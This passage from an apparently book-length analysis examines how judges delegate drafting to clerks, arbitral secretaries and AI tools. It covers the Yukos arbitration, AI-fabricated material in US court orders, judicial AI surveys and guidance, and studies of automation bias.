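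The researchers analysed 4,642 administrative law judgments from 2020. They estimated each clerk's experience from the date the clerk's name first appeared in a published judgment. They measured standardisation by using software to compare each judgment with the others the same clerk had signed.

Experienced clerks' judgments were less standardised and contained slightly fewer references, as the researchers expected. But they were longer, by about 54 characters for every 100 days of experience, so ten more years would add about 2,000 characters to an average judgment of 14,600. Mascini and Holvast suspect that experienced clerks get more complicated cases, although Dutch courts are supposed to assign most cases at random. The study covered only published judgments, which made up 5.9% of the year's administrative cases, and the researchers could not see what the judges had changed in the drafts.

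In the Dutch data on standardisation, the judgments that a single clerk signed tended to vary more if that clerk was more experienced. This complicates Rosenthal and Yoon's approach, which treats variety in a judge's opinions as a sign of several writers.

Even a perfect method of identifying authors would not show who chose the outcome. A style test would identify the clerk as the author if the judge in the warehouse case read the whole file, gave the clerk the result and the reasons, and checked the draft. It would identify the judge as the author if she adopted the clerk's recommendation without opening the file but wrote every sentence herself.

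### The assistant in the Yukos arbitration

This distinction decided a dispute over one of the largest arbitration awards ever made. Three companies that had owned shares in Yukos, a Russian oil company, claimed that Russia had unlawfully taken their investments. In July 2014, three arbitrators sitting in The Hague agreed and ordered Russia to pay sums that total just over $50 billion. Vlas (2021) lists the sums in his opinion as an adviser to the Dutch Supreme Court.

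Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside. One of its arguments was that the arbitrators' assistant, Martin Valasek, had written much of the text. Parties choose arbitrators personally, so an arbitrator may not pass the job of deciding to somebody else. Puertas and Álvarez, in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries*, set out Russia's evidence:

- Valasek billed 2,625 hours in the second phase of the case, while the arbitrators averaged 1,661 each. Two secretaries billed another 5,232 hours between them, and Russia argued that they had already done the administrative work.
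- The arbitrators had introduced Valasek as a contact for the parties' questions, without mentioning any work on the substance of the case.
- Two linguists compared the awards with earlier writings by Valasek and the three arbitrators. Both were more than 95% certain that he had written a large part of the chapters on Russia's preliminary objections, its liability and the damages. One put his share at no less than 60–70%, and the other at no less than 41%.

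Russia had also asked for a rough breakdown of Valasek's work. The arbitrators and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, refused, saying that a breakdown would reveal confidential deliberations.

The linguists' figures are both minimums, so they can both be true, but the gap between them suggests that the answer depended heavily on the method. The linguists used writing by four people for comparison but none by the two secretaries, so any passages the secretaries had drafted could have distorted the results.

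In February 2020 the Court of Appeal of The Hague rejected Russia's argument, even assuming that Valasek had contributed significantly to the three chapters. It reasoned that the linguists could identify the likely writer, but not whether he had written on his own authority or on the arbitrators' instructions. The court said arbitrators may use an assistant's drafts if they check them "for correctness and completeness" and take responsibility for them. Russia had not argued that the arbitrators had accepted Valasek's drafts indiscriminately.

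The court also inferred nothing from the hours, because organising the material in such an enormous case could take a very long time. It found that the arbitrators had failed to inform the parties fully about Valasek's role, but did not consider this serious enough to set the awards aside. It would have been serious if they had delegated substantive decisions to him or given him final responsibility for part of the awards.

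The court was right that writing a chapter is different from deciding what it should conclude. Its standard is sensible, since an arbitrator who really checks a draft for correctness and completeness should catch the assistant's mistakes. But Russia had to prove that the arbitrators had not done this, and the best evidence would have been their instructions to Valasek, his drafts and their corrections, all of which were confidential. Puertas and Álvarez think the decision is sound but acknowledge that a challenger can hardly obtain the evidence it seems to require. They also argue that secrecy is not a compelling reason to withhold a general description of what an assistant did.

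Puertas and Álvarez describe a stricter rule, proposed in 2014 by the lawyers Polkinghorne and Rosenberg, that would have barred secretaries from drafting any substantive part of an award. Parties could enforce that rule more easily, because they would have to prove only who wrote the text. But it would also forbid an assistant to write up, however accurately, a decision the arbitrators had made entirely themselves.

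### What the later courts decided

The litigation went on for another five years, mostly about other issues.

| Court | Authorship argument | Effect on the awards |
|---|---|---|
| District Court of The Hague, 2016 | Not the basis of the ruling | Set aside because Russia had not validly agreed to arbitrate |
| Court of Appeal of The Hague, February 2020 | Rejected | Reinstated |
| Dutch Supreme Court, December 2020 | Provisionally judged unlikely to succeed | Enforcement could continue |
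| Dutch Supreme Court, November 2021 | Rejected | Sent to Amsterdam on the fraud claim alone |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2024 | No longer at issue | Left standing because Russia had raised fraud too late |
| Dutch Supreme Court, October 2025 | No longer at issue | Left standing for good |

In December 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands considered the authorship argument when Russia asked it to suspend enforcement. Russia complained that the Court of Appeal had passed over its offer to prove Valasek's part in the decision-making. The Supreme Court thought this complaint too unlikely to succeed to justify a suspension.

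The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) gave the final Dutch ruling on this point on 5 November 2021. It summarised Russia's complaint about the assistant and dismissed it with very little reasoning, under a provision that allows abbreviated reasons. The Court of Appeal's decision is therefore the only full explanation by a Dutch court of why the awards survived this challenge. The rejection of Russia's complaint about the arbitrators' mandate was final, according to the Supreme Court's *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal's Judgement in arbitration case Yukos* (2021).

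The same judgment gave Russia a partial victory on a separate claim, that the shareholders had lied and withheld documents during the arbitration. The Court of Appeal had wrongly held that Russia could not raise fraud in this type of proceeding, so the Supreme Court sent that issue to a court in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam court refused to consider it because Russia had not raised it until the appeal, and the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last challenge on 17 October 2025 (Wilts, 2025, *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling*), in a ruling that was not about Valasek.

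An English court had taken a similar approach to assistants in *P v Q* (2017). Mr Justice Popplewell held that an arbitrator must not give up or impair his personal role in deciding. But he also held that asking for or receiving a secretary's views on the substance of a decision does not by itself show that the arbitrator failed to decide for himself. He thought this was especially true in that case because the arbitrator was an experienced judge, used to hearing suggestions from junior legal assistants without being inappropriately influenced by them.

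That assumption is reasonable for a junior assistant whose work the arbitrator could easily have done himself. It is weaker for one who, like Valasek, spent nearly 1,000 more hours on the case than the average arbitrator. Such an assistant may hold much of what Aghion and Tirole call "real authority".

### An arbitrator accused of using ChatGPT

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the suspected writer was an AI system. LaPaglia, a consumer, had lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. In April 2025, LaPaglia petitioned a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by handing his job to ChatGPT.

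The petition relied on circumstantial evidence. The arbitrator had told the lawyers that he had once used ChatGPT to write a short article. He issued a 29-page award fifteen days after the final brief, over the winter holidays. The petition also alleged that the award contained factual claims that were untrue or that nobody had presented at the hearing. LaPaglia's side had also entered a passage from the award into ChatGPT and got the response that it looked like the work of AI.

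These are one side's allegations, and they differ in strength. The remark about the article shows only that the arbitrator knew how to use the tool. A person can write 29 pages in fifteen days. ChatGPT's answer is very weak evidence unless we know how often it gives the same answer about human-written text. The allegedly invented facts matter most, because an arbitrator who checked the award against the record should have removed them, whether they came from an AI system, an assistant or his own faulty memory.

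Software built to detect AI-written text should be more accurate than asking a chatbot, but proving who wrote a particular ruling would still be difficult. Suppose AI drafted 100 of 1,000 rulings, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 90 AI drafts and 18 rulings that people wrote, so one flag in six would be wrong. If judges edited the AI drafts enough to cut the detection rate to 40%, the detector would miss 60 of them, and nearly a third of its flags would be wrong.

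A detector's error rates on essays or news articles may not apply to judicial opinions, which are full of standard phrases and quotations. New AI models may also write differently from the ones used to test the detector. A judge could also give a model her past opinions and ask it to imitate them. The writing of Easterbrook's clerks became almost undetectable after they had worked with him for months, and a model could draw on all 1,630 of his opinions. As of 2026, a detector's result may justify a closer look at a ruling, but it is not enough on its own to prove that AI wrote it.

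Even a detector that correctly identifies AI-written text could mislead readers about who decided the case. It may flag an opinion if the judge worked out the reasons herself and asked an AI system to polish the wording. If she asked the system who should win and then wrote up its answer in her own words, the detector will probably find nothing.

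## Using AI drafts in chambers

Software cannot reliably detect which rulings AI helped write. Most of what outsiders know about AI in judges' chambers therefore comes from judges who answered a survey and from a few orders that cited nonexistent cases or people.

### What federal judges report

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey in December 2025 to 502 US federal judges, picked at random from 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, trial and appeals judges. Of the 112 who replied, 69 (61.6%) had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. The two most common tools were the AI research feature in the legal database Westlaw, which 38.4% had used, and ChatGPT, which 28.6% had used.

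Of the 110 judges who answered a survey question about which tasks they used AI for, 30% used it for legal research and 15.5% to review documents. Far fewer used it on the ruling itself. Two used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents for the case file, and three to edit them. Five said AI informed their decisions. Two said they used it to make decisions, but they were not asked which ones.

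The judges reported somewhat more use by their staff, including 39.8% for legal research. The true figure is probably higher, because some judges did not know what their staff did. One judge used no AI tools but had a spouse who used them and passed on the research.

Four of the 32 magistrate judges used AI daily, compared with one of the 43 trial judges. These numbers are small, but a trial judge who never uses AI may still adopt a magistrate judge's recommendation that came partly from an AI system.

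The researchers also asked 108 of the judges what they let their staff do.

| Policy on staff use of AI | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 24.1% |
| Nobody works in the judge's chambers | 4.6% |

The labels are a poor guide to the actual rules. One judge who chose "permitted and encouraged" had a firm policy against using AI to generate the content of orders or opinions. Another, who chose "formally prohibited", let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research, so the two chambers may work in much the same way.

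With 112 replies, the 61.6% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The 390 judges who did not reply create much more uncertainty. If none of them had used AI, the figure for the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Jaitley and colleagues acknowledge that judges' interest in AI, or their comfort in admitting to using it, may have affected whether they answered. Some answers also conflict, since fifteen judges reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly, and then said they did not use AI in their work. The survey is good evidence that many judges have tried AI, but weak evidence of how much they rely on it.

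### Eleven plaintiffs who had not sued

In June 2025 teachers, students, parents and organisations sued to block a Mississippi law, House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge, issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly stops officials from enforcing a law while the court considers it further.

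A law clerk had prepared the draft with Perplexity, an AI search tool. Wingate (2025) explained this three months later, after Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked him about it. He wrote in his letter that the clerk used the tool to compile public information from the case file. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but this early draft reached the public record before any review. Wingate did not say who had posted it or whether he had read it first.

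Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists what the missing review would have had to catch:

- The order named eleven plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, including the Mississippi Library Association and a Black student union.
- It named two defendants, the state's commissioner of higher education and its superintendent of education, whom nobody had sued.
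- It attributed four phrases to House Bill 1193, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in it.
- It cited sworn statements from four people who do not appear in the record.
- It stated, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. This took no special skill, because defendants generally know who the plaintiffs are.

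Wingate's court then removed the order from the public record and posted a corrected version that kept the original date of 20 July. The state asked the court to restore the first order and mark it as superseded. Wingate refused and called the errors "clerical". He later explained that he had wanted to keep people, including those without lawyers, from citing a faulty draft. He also said that the record noted the replacement. Marking the old order as superseded would have met the same concern without hiding the order. The appeals judges could read the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and they called this lucky.

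Wingate used "clerical" to mean that his chambers had failed to confirm some information but had not gone wrong in its core legal reasoning. That description fits the wrong names but not the invented phrases, because the plaintiffs were arguing that the law was too vague and restricted speech, and a judge cannot assess that without knowing what the law says.

The corrected order contained another mistake, a citation to *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a decision of the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states. No such case exists. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, notes that the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025. In his October letter, Wingate did not mention the citation and blamed the errors on the release of an unreviewed draft. That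 explanation covers the first order but not the second, which the chambers issued after the state had warned it that the text was unreliable. Either nobody looked up every case in the second order, or somebody did and failed to notice that *Cousins* does not exist.

### A new judge for the case

In August 2025 Wingate granted a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the law until the end of the case. The state appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. This is a different court from the Louisiana state court that left prisoners' petitions unread.

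At the hearing on 31 August 2026, the judges asked whether another judge should take over the case. Rob McDuff, the plaintiffs' lawyer, agreed that the errors were serious but said AI had not told Wingate to grant the restraining order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). One judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision (Law360, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*).

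McDuff may well have been right about the outcome. Wingate ruled for the plaintiffs again after his chambers had removed most of the errors, though a judge who has already ruled one way may be slow to change his mind. But the reasons in the draft were wrong about what the law banned and who had given evidence, and those errors passed into a ruling issued under Wingate's name. On those points the delegate had real authority, whether the mistakes came from Perplexity or the clerk.

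On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's court to assign the case to another judge. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the proceedings "a botch job" and cited the inventions and what he considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined the opinion. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed with the result but joined only its final paragraph. The panel did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction on Wingate.

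Smith also wrote that the trial court, or "its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. This is a much more serious charge than carelessness, and the invented parties do little to support it, since a judge with an agenda would gain nothing by naming plaintiffs who could easily be found not to exist. The charge depends mainly on Smith's view of how Wingate read the precedents.

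The decision does not establish that AI fabrications alone are enough to undo a ruling. The false names appeared in an order issued before the injunction, and the majority also found legal errors. The plaintiffs bore most of the harm, losing their protection from the law while the case continues, although the mistakes came from the judge's chambers.

### Two more orders with invented material

Julien Neals, a federal trial judge in New Jersey, already had a rule against what happened in his chambers. Investors had sued the drug company CorMedix, and on 30 June 2025 Neals refused to dismiss the case. On 22 July, the same day Mississippi's lawyers filed their motion, a lawyer for CorMedix wrote to him about errors in the opinion. As Grassley (2025) summarised them, Neals had quoted the defendants saying things they denied saying, attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them,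 and misstated how other cases ended.

Neals explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone, against the policies of his chambers and the law school. He withdrew the opinion. In late August he issued a corrected one that again refused to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

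The invented cases in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) came from a lawyer outside the court. A Georgia trial judge refused to reopen a divorce in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order, as the State's lawyers did for the judge in *Jefferson v. Upton*. When the wife complained on appeal, the lawyer's brief cited eleven more cases that were invented or irrelevant, one of them to support a request for legal fees. The Georgia Court of Appeals suspected that an AI system had made up the fake cases. It vacated the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.

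Even if the trial judge has never used AI, a court that signs lawyers' drafts adopts anything the lawyers' AI tools made up. Lawyers and litigants have submitted a great deal of fabricated material. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* cites a count by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, of more than 1,700 cases involving AI fabrications.

In all three courts, the side that lost the ruling found the errors after the order came out. The same check catches mistakes in magistrate judges' reports, and it has the same weakness. A prisoner without a lawyer may not be able to look up a citation, and a party who has won has little reason to. We therefore cannot tell from these three cases how common such orders are, because in each one the losing side checked the order and anyone could confirm the mistakes with a search. A slight error in an AI system's description of a real case is much harder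 to notice.

### What the chambers changed

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the new procedures in the chambers of federal judges Wingate and Neals. In Wingate's chambers, a second law clerk must independently review every draft before it reaches him, and the final draft must have printed copies of all cited cases attached. Neals adopted a written ban on clerks and interns using AI to draft opinions or orders, and added several levels of review.

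Printing the cases is a good safeguard against invented ones, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, such as *Cousins*. It also lets the judge check whether the cases support the draft. But it would not have exposed the eleven plaintiffs, the four missing witnesses or the phrases that are not in the law. To find those, the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the complaint, the evidence and the text of House Bill 1193. The procedure would be stronger if the clerk attached those documents too.

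Neals's earlier policy had not stopped the intern. A written policy makes it harder for someone to claim ignorance, but it does not help the judge find out when someone breaks it. The review helps more with that, and it would be useful even if nobody in chambers used a chatbot, because clerks and lawyers also make mistakes.

According to Wingate's letter, the citation-checking software in his chambers uses AI, and his clerks verify its results. A judge who bans AI may have to decide whether the ban covers such software, and whether a clerk may read the AI summary that now appears above many Google results. One judge in the Northwestern survey asked whether predictive text was AI.

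### What the rules allow

The US federal courts have guidance but no binding national rule. An AI task force of judges and court staff issued it to all federal judges and their staff on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's first order. As the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes it, the task force

- cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases,
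- recommends extreme caution when using AI on novel legal questions,
- recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces,
- reminds judges that they are accountable for work done with AI, and
- encourages each court to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

These are interim suggestions. Grassley has called for more decisive and permanent policies.

New York's state courts are stricter about access. Court employees may use only AI tools on an approved list, and only after completing a training course (Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026)). An approved list can protect confidential documents and exclude the least reliable products, but it gives less protection against wrong answers from approved tools.

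The judiciary's guidance for England and Wales, last revised in October 2025, lists summarising long texts, preparing presentations and handling administrative work as potentially useful tasks for AI. It advises judges against using AI for legal analysis or for legal research that they cannot verify independently. Judges remain personally responsible for anything that goes out in their name.

American judges report nearly the opposite. Legal research is their most common use of AI in the Northwestern survey, mostly through tools connected to legal databases, which should invent fewer cases than a general chatbot. Jaitley and colleagues point out that these tools can still misstate what a real case decided. The English preference for summaries also carries a risk, because a summary can leave out page 47 of a deposition without saying anything false.

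The European Union regulates the systems as well as the people who use them. Its AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, do not count as high-risk. High-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. It is less clear how the high-risk category applies when an intern uses a general chatbot, because the category depends on a system's intended purpose.

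UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published voluntary guidelines for courts in December 2025. They treat AI as an aid to judges, not a replacement for them.

Most of these documents assume that a judge may delegate research or drafting but not judgment. This principle is sensible, but it does not settle whether a judge who has decided which side wins may let an AI system choose the reasons, as some judges let a clerk do.

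### Telling the parties

Courts disagree most about disclosure. The US task force recommends that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. English judges do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, whether or not they used AI.

Some judges disclose their use of AI without being required to. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a British tax tribunal had to decide whether the tax authority should hand over certain documents. Judge Christopher McNall said in his decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the judiciary makes available to judges, to summarise the papers. He had checked the summaries and had not used AI for legal research. He thought the case suited this approach because both sides had argued in writing and he did not have to decide whether any witness was telling the truth.

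Colombia's Constitutional Court requires more openness. Its ruling T-323 of 2024 concerned a judge in Cartagena who had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic boy's treatment. The judge asked ChatGPT questions and included the answers in his ruling. The Court found that this did not violate due process, because he had reached and explained his decision before consulting ChatGPT. But it held that judges must be transparent about using AI and must not let it replace their own reasoning, and it ordered the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines.

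Deciding a case before reading ChatGPT's answers is a good way for a judge to avoid adopting them, but it is hard to prove. The order of the paragraphs in a ruling doesn't show when the judge first read the answers. A dated note of his tentative decision would be better evidence.

Disclosure helps most when it gives the parties something to check. The Colombian judge printed the answers, so a lawyer could object to any that were wrong. McNall told the parties which tool he had used and what for, so a lawyer could look for arguments the decision overlooked. A bare statement that a judge "used AI" would allow neither check, because it could mean anything from correcting a comma to writing a complete draft.

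One reasonable argument against requiring judges to disclose AI use is that courts do not tell the parties which paragraphs a law clerk drafted. But this comparison is a weak defence, because the secrecy of clerks' work is one reason losing parties find it so hard to show that a judge did not do her own. Another argument is that a judge who has verified every line may fear that mentioning AI will only invite an appeal. If only judges who disclose AI use face challenges, fewer will disclose it. Requiring disclosure only when AI has contributed to the reasons or summarised the evidence would spare judges from reporting trivial uses.

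### Penalties for judges

Lawyers who cite invented cases have faced fines, removal from cases and referral for professional discipline. In *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley objected that some judges seem to think "accountability runs only one way". He noted that in a case assigned to one of the two judges he had written to, a magistrate judge had publicly criticised a lawyer for using AI in a brief.

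In November 2026 Michelle Hinchey, a New York state senator, introduced a bill to change this for the state's judges. Judges could still use AI, but issuing an order that contained "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or cases that do not exist, would count as misconduct. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which can already publicly admonish judges or remove them, would decide how culpable the judge was, whether the fabrications affected the outcome and whether to impose a sanction. Hinchey plans to press for the bill in the 2027 session.

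The bill's trigger is clear, since it is much easier to establish whether a case exists than whether a judge such as Eleanor Ross delegated too much. But the trigger is also narrow. It would plainly cover the *Cousins* citation but might not cover the eleven plaintiffs and the four witnesses, which were invented facts rather than invented law. A judge could also avoid the penalty by checking every citation against a database, without reading the cases or verifying any facts.

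A judge who fears punishment may also be slower to admit what went wrong. Neals withdrew his opinion once his chambers learned of the errors, and later explained where they came from. A commission that treats prompt correction as a reason for leniency would encourage more judges to do the same.

### Why some judges want AI and others ban it

The judges who favour AI mostly want to save time. One called it a "huge time saver" for summarising transcripts and finding particular testimony. Others in the survey hoped to use it for case chronologies or short routine orders. Amy Cyphert, a law professor in West Virginia, told Axios that AI could add great value in the federal courts but could also damage public confidence, which is already historically low.

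AI could also give the judge more control. If the judge in the warehouse case uses an AI search tool to find everything the manager said about safety reports, she may reach page 47 in seconds and can read it herself. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this raises *E*, the chance that the superior knows the answer, while asking AI for a finished draft leaves *E* unchanged. If *E* rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the subordinate's chance of knowing the answer stays at 0.9, the share of decisions the subordinate effectively makes falls from 81% to 63%.

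The search tool could miss page 47, and the judge might then be more confident than if she had never searched. She can check the passages it finds much more easily than she can discover the ones it missed.

Three judges, Maritza Braswell, Scott Schlegel and Xavier Rodriguez, founded the Judicial AI Consortium to teach their colleagues about these tools. Rodriguez also helped conduct the Northwestern survey, in which only 38.9% of judges recalled their court administration offering AI training. Braswell worries that the attention to invented cases distracts from other problems, such as bias. Schlegel thinks judges need to be more careful than lawyers because an error in a signed order becomes the law.

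Some evidence also supports judges who ban AI. One of them let clerks try CoCounsel, a legal AI tool, and the whole chambers agreed that the risks of using it for research and decisions outweighed the benefits. In another chambers, a clerk who had finished a memo asked an AI system to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. The judge did not know which system the clerk had used, and newer ones should do much better, but a clerk with less time might have started from the AI's memo instead of writing her own. Checking AI output also uses up some of the time that AI saves, and experiments suggest that telling reviewers to check it carefully is often not enough.

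Many judges let clerks use AI for research but not for drafting. "We make the decision. We write the opinions," one explained. This keeps the discipline of writing inside the chambers, but it gives less control over the material the writer works from. A clerk who asks an AI tool for the leading cases and reads all ten that it returns has followed the rule. But if the tool has left out an eleventh that goes the other way, neither the clerk nor the judge may ever learn of it.

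## How well people catch errors in AI reasoning

A judge who lets clerks use AI depends on someone in chambers to notice the AI's mistakes. Researchers have tested judges with computer-generated risk scores and given hundreds of judges an AI assistant. But the most detailed recent experiment on catching AI's legal errors used law students.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. It is hard to measure because a judge who agrees with a correct recommendation may have checked it thoroughly or not at all. Researchers therefore need cases in which the machine is wrong, and a comparison group that works without it, since people also make mistakes on their own. The bias does the most harm when people accept a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right.

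### Judges who see a risk score

In the early 2000s Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. A score below a cutoff came with a recommendation to keep the person out of prison or jail, but the judge could ignore it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, with no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration.

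Their 2019 working paper compares people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who were almost identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So judges paid attention to the score. But they followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of prison or jail, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

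Judges departed from the scores most clearly for young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by 4. A judge who departs from the score because she thinks a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence has not made an error, though the departure looks like a mistake when treated as a prediction of crime.

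The best test of such advice is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. Court commissioners, judicial officers who hold the first hearing after an arrest, chose between releasing someone on a signature and requiring cash bail. In a random half of hearings, they saw a risk score and a recommendation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. Commissioners who saw the recommendation agreed with it 75.5% of the time, while those who never saw it reached the same result 69.9% of the time. Most of the agreement was therefore not due to reliance on the advice, since seeing it raised agreement by only about one decision in eighteen.

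It is hard to tell whether those changes were improvements, because nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment solves this problem. Suppose that *H* people in every 100 would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. A commissioner makes a mistake by releasing someone who then offends, or by requiring bail from one of the *H*. In an invented example:

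- Without the score, commissioners release 74 people, of whom 15 offend and 59 do not. They make 15 + (*H* − 59) mistakes, or *H* − 44.
- With the score, they release 70, of whom 14 offend and 56 do not. They make 14 + (*H* − 56) mistakes, or *H* − 42.

*H* is the same in both groups because the score was shown at random, so the score added two mistakes per hundred people, whatever *H* is. In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference. They also found that following the recommendations automatically would have been worse, mainly because it would have required bail unnecessarily from more people. But seeing the recommendations did not make commissioners noticeably better at choosing which ones to reject.

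The trial's final results were similar. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that commissioners shifted modestly towards the recommendations. However, 28% of people whose scores the commissioners saw were involved in new crimes, compared with 27% of the others. The researchers' best guess is that the scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, crime would hardly have changed even if commissioners had used the advice very well.

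Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and found no sign so far that judges rely too much on risk scores. They also describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom beat the algorithm when they overrode it and made better use of facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

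This is reassuring about risk scores but less so about AI drafts. A commissioner who sees a score still hears about the charge and has to form a view, whereas a judge who gets an AI summary may not read the material they would have used to form their own.

### Law students check an AI system's reading of debt cases

AI might help Los Angeles courts check debt collection cases for mistakes. Companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors, who respond in only 6% of cases. When a debtor doesn't respond, the company asks for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour because nobody has contested the claim. Courts usually rely on the losing side to point out mistakes, but in these cases it almost never does. Staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

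In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the company's request. The court should have refused the request entirely in 4% of them, for example because the company had sued too late, and should have reduced the amount in another 10%.

The researchers then built an assistant that marks whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. They recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes to review each of twelve cases. The researchers compared the students' answers with the majority view of three trained research assistants.

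| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% correct | 87% | 88% |
| Size of the debt when the lender wrote it off | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested is no more than the complaint asked for | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Across all seven requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students working alone and took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. They also caught more defects, about 75 of 89 (84%) compared with about 67 of 89 (75%) for students working alone. These totals count a defect each time a student reviewed the case.

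The students noticed most of the assistant's mistakes. They also showed automation bias, accepting some of its wrong recommendations on questions that the unaided group had answered correctly. They gained more from its correct advice than they lost this way. Students with the assistant usually did only one to three percentage points better than the assistant alone, and the researchers could not establish that this gain was real. On the last requirement in the table, they did slightly worse than the assistant alone.

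The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. The task was also unusually easy to check. A student who doubts the date of the last payment can click on the quotation and read it. A claim that a precedent does not apply is much harder to check, because there may be no single sentence that settles it.

### Mistakes that read well

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports interviews with public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer. Some thought misleading summaries and misreadings of cases were harder to detect than invented citations. One had asked a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool gave a plausible answer and cited a real case that did not support it.

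A confident tone is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law. They did well on established contract principles, but where Parliament had recently changed the law, as with a 2018 amendment on enforcing contracts, their rate of high-confidence errors reached 31.7%. The same project surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had encountered fabricated citations said they checked more often, which suggests that people learn to verify after AI has misled them.

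An AI's tone affects how people use its answers. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 members of the public answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. The same wording might help a judge, but only if the model expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

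Better models make fewer mistakes, which makes checking their work more tedious. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, describes a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those written by other professors. A reviewer who spends 37 seconds on each point, as the students in Los Angeles did, will meet a mistake about every twelve minutes if the AI system is wrong on 5% of points, and about every two hours if it is wrong on 0.5%. At the lower rate, she may reasonably start to doubt that checking is worthwhile.

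### Requiring a person to check

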